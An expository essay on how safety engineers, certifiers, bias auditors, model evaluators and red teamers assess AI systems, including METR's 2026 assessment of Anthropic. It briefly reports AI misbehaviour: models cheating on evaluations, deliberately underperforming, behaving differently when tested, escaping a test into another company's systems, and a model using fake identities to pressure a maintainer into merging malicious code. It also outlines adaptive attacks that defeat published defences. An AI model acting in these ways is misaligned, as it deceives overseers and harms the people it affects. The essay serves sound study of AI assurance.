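Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, argues that AI developers have borrowed this vocabulary without the discipline behind it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) separates value alignment, which concerns whether a system does what people intend, from safety, which concerns whether it causes harm. A system can do what its makers intended and still be dangerous. Khlaaf proposes an operational design domain for AI, a statement of the conditions in which a system should work. Makers of self-driving cars write one when they restrict a car to certain roads and weather.

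In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism". They argue that safety always concerns a specific use. Aviation regulators, for example, approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and no test exists for vehicles in general. A model's scores on general puzzles are therefore weak evidence of how well it would select military targets.

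Khlaaf and Myers West also object to letting companies choose their own risk limits. In their account of nuclear power and defence, democratic institutions first decide how much risk the public will tolerate, and a safety case then shows that a system stays within that limit. They read Google DeepMind's safety framework as using the safety case to set the limit. A company that works this way both sets the limit and judges whether it has met it. They also worry that military officials who see the words "safety case" will assume a system meets established military standards.

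*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) offers a partial reply, arguing that limiting AI safety to work that uses the methods of safety engineering excludes some projects that reduce harm from AI in other ways. Feakins and colleagues agree with much of the criticism but think developers can repair their safety cases, for instance by keeping a hazard log and gathering evidence from the start of development.

A later incident has weakened one part of the criticism. In 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West dismissed concerns about models' autonomy as speculative and unverifiable. A year later, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into another company's systems, although nobody had deployed them for any specific use. The demand for context still holds, because engineers could have treated the test itself as the context and analysed its hazards. The demand for a public decision on tolerable risk also still holds,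 and better engineering cannot meet it.

### Who writes a safety case, and who reviews it

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings emergent complexity. The company was still working on a framework for them. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out layers of protection for research, staff use and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next.

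OpenAI's own people make most of the decisions about its safeguards. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which it is now rewriting, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme (pursue hidden goals against its developers' wishes). The paper warns that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken a developer's own safety case.

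OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate the company's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. All four organisations come from AI research and model evaluation. So although OpenAI aspires to the kind of document engineers produce, it has not turned to safety engineers for outside review in this programme.

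An independent reviewer can also fail. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An official inquiry found that BAE Systems' safety case for the Nimrod had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft. Many people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, did not check the work properly. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely confirm what people already believe.

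### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means

Certification bodies mostly examine how an organisation manages AI. Their main standard is ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, which sets requirements for an AI management system: the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation directs its AI work. The organisation must

- define which of its activities the system covers and who is responsible for them;
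- assess the risks of its AI and the possible effects on individuals and society;
- decide how to treat those risks, compare its safeguards with the 38 controls in the standard's annex, and justify leaving any of them out;
- audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what went wrong.

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, requires an initial audit in two stages. The auditors first examine the organisation's documents and readiness, then check whether staff do what the documents describe. They return at least once a year, and the client must renew its certificate after three years. A certifier may not also design the client's management system, which avoids the self-review that arises when AIUC helps companies meet its own standard. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, also requires certifiers of AI management systems to use auditors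 who understand AI technologies and their risks, and to allow enough time for the complexity of the client's systems.

Accreditation bodies then check the certifiers. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, examines a certifier's procedures and the competence of its staff, and watches its auditors at work with a client. In September 2025, UKAS was conducting these witnessed assessments in the UK, the United States, China and India. By then it had also formed a technical committee to define good certification and hired AI specialists under contract. Seven certifiers were close to accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, and 12 more had applications under way. The seven included BSI, LRQA and the accounting firm Schellman, so accountants compete for this work too.

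An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier judges the organisation, whereas notified bodies under the EU's AI Act assess certain products. Neither the certifier nor UKAS has to test a model. An old criticism of ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, is that a company could get a certificate for a useless product as long as it documented the process.

The serious version of this criticism is that minimal and thorough work can both comply. Suppose two companies sell tools that rank job applicants. The first has its managers fill in a short form about the tool's effects on applicants and approve it at a quarterly meeting. The second interviews rejected applicants, compares results across ethnic groups and delays a release because of what it finds. If both companies follow a documented procedure and review it, both may receive the same certificate.

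Process standards are still defensible. A single standard has to suit a hospital, a bank and a video game studio, and no fixed test score would make sense for all of them. A score that seemed demanding in 2023 would also be trivial by now. A management system requires a company to name somebody responsible and to keep records that an investigator can use after an accident, and annual visits discourage the company from abandoning its procedures once certified. An auditor can also object if the company's safeguards plainly fall short of the risks it has identified. A certificate is therefore useful evidence that an organisation manages AI deliberately, but weak evidence that a particular system is safe.

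OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists ISO 42001 among the standards that inform its approach. Citing a standard is a much smaller commitment than letting a certifier check compliance.

### Missing specifications and rare failures

Engineers normally verify a system against a specification. For a train's brakes, they can specify how quickly the train must stop at each speed and weight, then test whether it does. Nobody can write an equivalent specification for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list every request it might receive or define the right answer to each.

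*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron and that simpler systems will often be the better choice where safety is critical. This is good advice for a hospital choosing software to calculate drug doses, but it helps much less with general-purpose models that people already use for thousands of tasks.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued in 2021 that the field should adopt the safety practices of other engineering professions. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a forum post responding to him, jokes that almost nobody working on the alignment of highly capable AI demands that the field write a specification. Specifying what must never happen partly avoids the difficulty of writing one. "The agent must not reach the internet during training" is precise enough to test. "The model must not mislead users"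 is also a prohibition, but assessors would disagree about many cases.

Rare failures cause a different problem. Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce the scale of Safety Integrity Levels (SILs), which engineers use to say how reliably a safety function must work when something calls on it. The clean-sample formula gives the number of tests without a failure that would support each level with 95% confidence:

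| Level | Highest permitted chance of failure per demand | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10% | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 1% | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.01% | About 30,000 |

A developer can easily run 30,000 prompts, which is enough to test for these levels if the prompts resemble real use. But even SIL 4 permits up to 100 failures per million demands, which would be far too many if each failure could kill thousands of people.

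For airliners, regulators expect a catastrophic system failure to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

Aircraft engineers therefore rely on arguments about design. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours and the aircraft needs only one of them, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This argument applies poorly to barriers around an AI agent, because the skill that gets an agent through one barrier may also get it through the next. No one can yet read a large model's internal workings well enough to rule out dangerous behaviour from its design. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods, which prove mathematically that software meets its specification, to be hard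 to apply to such models, since engineers have long doubted that these methods are practical even for simpler software.

### Engineers' weak legal hold on software

Unlike accountants, most people who build or test software have no professional licence that can be revoked. American states license engineers, but many exempt those who work for industrial companies and don't offer their services to the public. The national council that writes the licensing exams introduced one for software engineering in 2013 and withdrew it in 2019, after only 81 candidates had taken it over five sittings.

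Canadian regulators have had trouble protecting even the title "software engineer". Engineers Canada, the federation of provincial and territorial regulators, maintains that only licensed engineers should use it. In 2023, an Alberta court refused to stop employees of Jobber, a software company, from using the title without a licence. The province then changed its law to allow this.

In Abbott's terms, engineers have a strong claim to safety work in the workplace but a weak one in law. In 2025 the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma proposed changing this by making AI engineering a licensed profession. People who build commercial AI products would need standardised training, proof of competence and a licence. They would have to follow technical and ethical standards written by their profession, and a professional tribunal could end their careers for malpractice.

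Sharma's example is the rush to build AI tools during the COVID-19 pandemic. Developers produced hundreds within months, some in under four weeks, and reviewers found basic errors in how the tools were trained and tested. Hospitals were already using some of the tools. Sharma argues that a licensed engineer would hesitate to sell such a product, and could refuse an employer's order to cut corners by citing the risk of malpractice.

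Sharma acknowledges that the scholar Bryan Choi doubts whether a professional standard of care suits AI engineers, because the field is young and lacks agreed standards. Sharma replies that these are reasons to create a profession, which would force the field to mature. Organising a profession could speed up agreement on standards, but a tribunal that started too early would have to punish people for breaking rules that the field might soon find wrong.

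The proposal covers the people who build AI, so it would not by itself produce independent auditors. It could still improve safety cases if the law required a licensed engineer to sign each one. The signer would have something personal to lose by approving a careless argument, although they would usually work for the developer.

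## Data scientists and model evaluators: measuring behaviour

Data scientists and model evaluators study how an AI system behaves in use by measuring properties of its outputs, such as the share of women a hiring tool recommends or the share of programming tasks a model completes. They can provide direct evidence of the system's behaviour, which an accountant's attestation or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate usually lacks. But someone first has to choose a measure that reflects the risk, because an accurate measurement of the wrong property gives little assurance.

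Bias auditors compare how a tool treats different groups of people, usually using records of its real use. Frontier model evaluators give tasks to a general-purpose model to find out whether it could do something dangerous. New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools and prescribes how to measure bias, while frontier evaluators mostly have to devise their own measurements.

### The impact ratio under Local Law 144

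New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human decisions by scoring, classifying or recommending candidates for jobs and promotions. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers using such software must obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates that the software is being used.

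The city's rules turn the audit into arithmetic. The auditor works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its members whom the tool selects, and compares it with the rate of the group that does best:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job and the tool selects 300 of the men and 210 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70. Federal employment agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 has complied with it and may keep using the tool, although other laws still forbid discrimination.

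Auditors must calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combined ratios can reveal a disparity that doesn't appear in the separate ones. For example, a tool might select 30% of Black men and white women but 20% of white men and Black women. If the four groups are equal in size, men and women both have a selection rate of 25%, and so do Black and white applicants. The ratios for sex and for race are then 1.0, but the ratio for Black women is 0.67.

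### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio says nothing about accuracy. A tool that drew names from a hat would have a ratio close to 1.0, although it would be useless to the employer and unfair to the best candidates. A tool can also be accurate for one group and close to random for another:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 300 | 300 |
| Applicants the tool selects | 300 | 300 |
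| Qualified applicants the tool selects | 240 | 90 |

The impact ratio here is a perfect 1.0, yet a qualified man has an 80% chance of selection and a qualified woman has a 30% chance, which is no better than an unqualified woman's. The auditor would need to know who was qualified to discover this, and employers rarely have good information about applicants they rejected. The city avoided this problem by choosing a measure that requires only the tool's decisions and the applicants' demographic groups.

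Many tools score each applicant and leave the choice to the employer. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. Half the men and half the women might do so, for a ratio of 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 5%, and that includes 8% of the men and 2% of the women, the ratio of their interview rates is 0.25.

Small samples also make the ratio less reliable. If a tool selects 30% of one group and 21% of another, the published ratio is 0.70 however many people applied, and the rules do not require a margin of error. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for that gap with 1,000 applicants in each group, but with 100 in each, a gap at least that large would appear about 14% of the time even if the tool treated everyone alike.

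The required calculation does not cover age or disability. It also does not show whether the tool measures anything relevant to the job, a question more familiar to social scientists.

### Who may do a bias audit

Under Local Law 144 and the city's rules, an independent auditor must be capable of objective and impartial judgement. The auditor must not have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The definition does not require a degree, licence or accreditation. The employer or the vendor can choose the auditor and pay the fee.

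Specialist firms such as BABL AI and Holistic AI took up the work, as did DCI Consulting, which already advised employers on the statistics of hiring. The required calculation is simple enough for an accountant, an economist or an industrial psychologist to do, so the law created a market without reserving it for any occupation. It also gave auditors little commercial reason to do more than the minimum, because a client who wants only to comply does not need an accuracy study.

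### Whether employers complied

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) looked for the audits during the law's first year. They had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool.

Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit that the students could find, but the rest did not necessarily break the law. Some used no such software. Others may have decided that their software did not "substantially assist" a decision, since employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them. Wright and colleagues used the term "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that ignores its duty.

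The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial watchdog, had more authority. In December 2025 the Comptroller's office published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the state's auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, compared with the one the department had found. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state's auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

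A review of 32 companies cannot establish a reliable rate for the whole city, and the "potential" breaches may turn out to have explanations. Comparing the two reviews is more informative because it suggests the department missed most of what a closer look would have found. The department has since promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting.

Neither Wright and colleagues nor the Comptroller's auditors measured whether the hiring tools discriminated. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) has since required a broader study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

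### From a threat to a score

Frontier evaluators have no standard formula like the impact ratio. METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute all begin by defining a threat. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, concentrates on whether AI systems could act autonomously beyond human control and could speed up AI research. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive people or pursue hidden goals. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examines several dangers, including AI help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons.

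Suppose the threat is that a model accelerates AI research so much that the developer's safeguards cannot keep up. That is too broad to test, so the evaluator asks something narrower, such as whether the model can carry out experiments that would take a skilled researcher a week.

The evaluator then builds tasks, such as making a training program run faster without changing its results, or finding out why an experiment failed. Human experts attempt the same tasks so that the evaluator knows how difficult they are. Tasks whose answers a computer can check are the easiest to run in large numbers, so the tests tend to favour well-specified work. Research also involves choosing which experiment should get a month of computing time, but that is much harder to score.

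The evaluator then tries to get the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. This means giving the model suitable tools and instructions, plenty of time and several attempts, and may mean using a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. If a model succeeds at a task in 2% of attempts, an evaluator has an 18% chance of seeing at least one success in ten attempts, and an 87% chance in 100. A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability, that the evaluator gave it too little help, or that it deliberately underperformed.

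A score can also be too high if a model finds a way to pass without doing the work. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 for both problems during an evaluation. The review turned up many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

To compare models across tasks of different difficulty, METR estimates a time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. If t is the length of a task, h is the horizon and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve has the form

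chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k).

A model with a horizon of eight hours and k = 1 has an 89% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 32-hour task. It reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of two hours or less. A headline that a model "can do eight hours of work" would omit a failure rate that few employers would accept from a person.

The evaluator also has to report how uncertain the score is. A model that completes 20 of 50 tasks has a success rate of 40%, with a 95% interval of roughly 26% to 54%. Running every task ten times would show how consistent the model is, but the sample would still be only 50 tasks. The interval accounts only for chance in which tasks were chosen, not for the possibility that all of them differ from the work that matters.

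### From a score to a judgement of risk

To estimate the danger from a model, an evaluator needs to know its capabilities, but also who can use it, what safeguards surround it and whether anybody would notice misuse. The developer holds much of this information. For GPT-5, METR asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". The answers increased METR's confidence that its results were not misleading, so that part of its conclusion depended on OpenAI answering truthfully.

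METR (2025) planned research on how benchmark scores relate to real-world abilities, a link that evaluators still understand poorly. Developers also have trouble making this link. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff to argue that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. In a May review, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

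METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A reader who saw only that METR agreed would have missed its finding that the report's evidence did not establish the conclusion.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR got a much closer look from 12 August to 29 October 2026, when its staff examined whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the work of about two and a half full-time people and held around 15 interviews. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens (the units in which companies meter the use of a model), which METR used mostly to analyse data.

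*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling its access to internal data unprecedented. Anthropic shared measurements from different stages of training, the computing power devoted to each, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR did not test the unreleased models, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to them. Model evaluators' work had become closer to an accountant's, as they inspected a company's records and questioned its staff. But they drew their own conclusion about the pace of research instead of attesting to a claim by managers.

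Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main evidence that METR could publish came from the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It dated an unreleased model from when most Anthropic employees could start using it. The interval reflects only uncertainty in the models' scores. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

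The estimate is a ratio of two growth rates, so the earlier rate matters as much as the recent one. Suppose the index had been rising by 15 points a year and now rises by 28.5. The ratio is then 1.9. If the earlier period was unusually slow and the normal rate was really 20 points, the ratio is only 1.4. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

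The scores of unreleased models make it more plausible that progress has lastingly accelerated, and only an evaluator with access to those models could have included them. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. METR called this subjective estimate substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help and at twice its old pace with it. AI was still not independently making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although staff saw early signs that it might.

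Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, tried to infer how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's capability as the product of computing power and better algorithms. If the two had contributed equally to growth and computing power still grows at the old rate, doubling the total requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. Cotra then assumes that research depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments:

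research output ∝ √(labour × computing power).

Cotra estimates that a company needs four to nine times as much labour to triple its output with the same computing power. She raises this to about ten times because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. That is close to the average from informal polls of Anthropic's staff, who put the boost to their own work at about 12 times.

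The match is weaker evidence than it looks. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The result also depends heavily on the overall acceleration assumed. If algorithms and computing power contribute equally, an acceleration of 1.3 implies about 2.6 times as much labour, and an acceleration of 3 implies 25 times as much, before any allowance for discoveries becoming harder. METR considered both accelerations plausible.

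### The redactions and the August risk report

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe. Bot Mutiny summarises these as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

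That is a serious reason, because if the redacted pages explain how to speed up AI research, publishing them could increase the danger METR was trying to assess. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

An audit can be useful even when its evidence is secret. Accountants also keep their working papers private, but other accountants and regulators can inspect many of them to check whether the opinion was justified. No outsider regularly inspects METR's redacted evidence. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. A subpoena could let somebody else examine the evidence without making it public.

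METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's public risk report said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered a speedup of more than two times plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the report's leading indicators.

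Brinsa reports that METR suggested calling this roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two. The numerical difference is tiny, but Anthropic's own safety policy set a threshold at a factor of two. Cotra explains that the threshold applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

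Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's assessment came out five days earlier, but the timing does not show that METR changed the company's mind, because Anthropic had already told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently.

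Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR worked. Investors might welcome evidence of rapid progress, while lawmakers might see it as a reason for restrictions. Anthropic therefore had commercial motives to make the acceleration look larger and to make it look smaller, and outsiders cannot tell from those motives alone which effect the redactions had.

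### Tests that go stale

A test stops being useful once models complete nearly all of it. Suppose the longest tasks in a test are ten that would each take an expert 16 hours. With k = 1 in the time-horizon formula, a model with a horizon of 160 hours would complete all ten 39% of the time, and one with a horizon of 1,600 hours would do so 91% of the time. A perfect score could easily come from either model, although the second can handle tasks ten times as long.

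Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have already saturated, and the company has become less sure of its "low" risk rating, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR has the same trouble with public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

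Evaluators can write longer tasks, but a task that takes an expert a month is expensive to build, and paying several experts to attempt it costs more. By the time the results are ready, developers may have a better model. This is partly why METR turned to company records and interviews at Anthropic. This evidence doesn't saturate as tasks do, but evaluators can get it only if the company cooperates.

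Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so good behaviour during an evaluation does not guarantee it in ordinary use.

### Independence without a licence

METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, so it is more financially independent of Anthropic than an accounting firm is of a paying client. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine. But METR depends on developers for access. During the assessment, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety work and making models more capable before METR had reached any conclusion on the matter. METR has also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

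The terms have improved in some respects. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions. For the November assessment, METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and could tell readers when a redaction mattered. Both arrangements depended on an agreement with the developer, and neither gave METR a legal right to return the next year.

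Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, responded that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The November assessment is weakest on repeatability, since nobody without the same internal data can redo the analysis.

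Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Research nonprofits therefore already share this work with a large commercial firm. Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise in what frontier models can do and how evaluations go wrong, but no examination tests for it, and the developer decides which evaluators have enough expertise.

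Model evaluators are not licensed and have no common code of conduct. One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic before or during the work, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Accountants have professional rules for such cases. METR had to choose its own safeguard, and another evaluator could have chosen not to disclose the conflict without breaking any rule of the occupation.

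Evaluators also lack a shared duty of care, an agreed standard of how careful they must be towards people who rely on their reports or might be affected by their tests. Bot Mutiny reports that during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities and used them to pressure a real person, who maintained a project on the code-sharing site GitHub, into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. A university researcher who planned to deceive a member of the public in an experiment would normally need an ethics committee's approval first. No equivalent requirement applies to all model evaluators, even when they test systems that can contact strangers on their own.

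## Security testers: attacking the system

Security testers deliberately try to make an AI system fail. If a model evaluator reports that a customer-service agent handles 98% of requests correctly, a security tester wants to know whether somebody could find and exploit the other 2%. Testers therefore describe AI risk by who might attack the system, what those attackers want and what they could achieve.

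The method comes from computer security, where penetration testers try to break into a client's network with the client's permission. A red team imitates a particular opponent. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that the US military was using the term by the 1960s for teams that played the Soviet Union. It also cites an older argument that red teaming "is not an audit", because people may share less about weaknesses if they treat it as one. Companies and standards now use red teaming for assurance anyway. AIUC-1, for example, requires it every quarter.

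### An engagement, step by step

Suppose a retailer hires a security firm to attack its AI agent, which reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and pays refunds of up to £200.

The testers and the retailer first agree on the scope and rules in writing. They name the version of the agent, the systems the testers may access, the dates and the person to call if something goes wrong. The testers might use invented customers in a copy of the system, so nobody loses real money. If the retailer excludes the payment software, a report that finds no problems is not evidence that payments are secure.

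The testers then describe the attacker. A dishonest customer can only send emails, an employee may be able to read the agent's instructions, and a criminal group may have months. Feffer and colleagues' list of planning questions includes whether the testers' resources realistically match the attacker's. Three people with two weeks cannot match a criminal group's time, but the retailer can partly compensate by giving them design documents that an outsider would not have.

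During the attack, the testers adapt to what the agent does and record each attempt so that others can repeat it. An agent may respond differently to the same email on another day, so they repeat any successful attack to see how often it works. They grade each finding by how easy the attack is and how much damage it could do.

| Finding | What the attacker needs | Possible damage | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
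| The agent refunds an item that nobody returned | A customer account | Up to £200 each time, many times over | High |
| The agent reveals another customer's address | That customer's order number | A privacy breach, one person at a time | Medium |
| The agent insults the retailer | A customer account | Embarrassment | Low |

Finally, the retailer fixes the problems and the testers try again. The retailer could have the payment software check every refund against the warehouse's record of returns, whatever the agent has decided. That would be safer than telling the agent to be more suspicious, which a new attack might get round. In the retest, the firm should try variations on the original attack and also confirm that honest customers still get their money, because otherwise an agent that refused every refund would pass.

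### What an attack success rate measures

Testers often summarise their results as an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that this usually means the share of the attacker's goals that testers achieved, rather than the share of attempts that worked. The number of attempts at each goal therefore makes a large difference. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the tester makes k independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

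1 − (1 − p)^k.

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because a published comparison allowed one attack method that many responses per goal but judged the other on a single response. The reported success rates were 89% for the first method and 31% for the second, but they do not show which was better, because the first had far more chances to succeed.

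Somebody also has to decide which attempts succeeded, and when there are thousands, testers usually leave this to another AI model. If the judge recognises a share TPR of real successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of failures, the expected result is

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

Suppose an attack really works 1% of the time, and the judge correctly labels 90% of successes but also counts 5% of failures as successes. The measured success rate is about 5.9%, and most of the reported successes are actually failures. The judge's errors can also differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two equally vulnerable systems have measured success rates of 46% and 60%, although the judge is 80% accurate on both.

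A developer's published figures need the same care. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety restrictions), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but the refusal rate doesn't show how much an attacker would gain by retrying. If every request had an 8.5% chance of getting through on each try, someone who tried 30 times would have a 93% chance of succeeding at least once. But if the same 8.5% of requests always got through and the rest never did, retrying a refused request would be useless. OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky, so a persistent attacker might lose access first.

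### When no attack succeeds

Suppose the testers make 300 attempts to obtain a false refund and all of them fail. The clean-sample formula gives an upper bound of about 1% on the success rate, but only for independent attempts of the same kind. Even if the bound held for a real attacker, one who succeeded 1% of the time would have a 95% chance of getting at least one refund in 300 attempts.

Attackers also adapt instead of trying inputs at random. They can study the defence, drop whatever fails and concentrate on whatever comes close. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences for language models, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

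Two of the defences try to keep a model focused on its user's instructions when it reads text from a stranger. A fixed set of attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time. Running more attacks from the fixed set would have made the 1% estimate more precise without revealing the weakness. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could fail, not how much computing that would take. A petty fraudster with less computing power might succeed less often against the retailer's agent.

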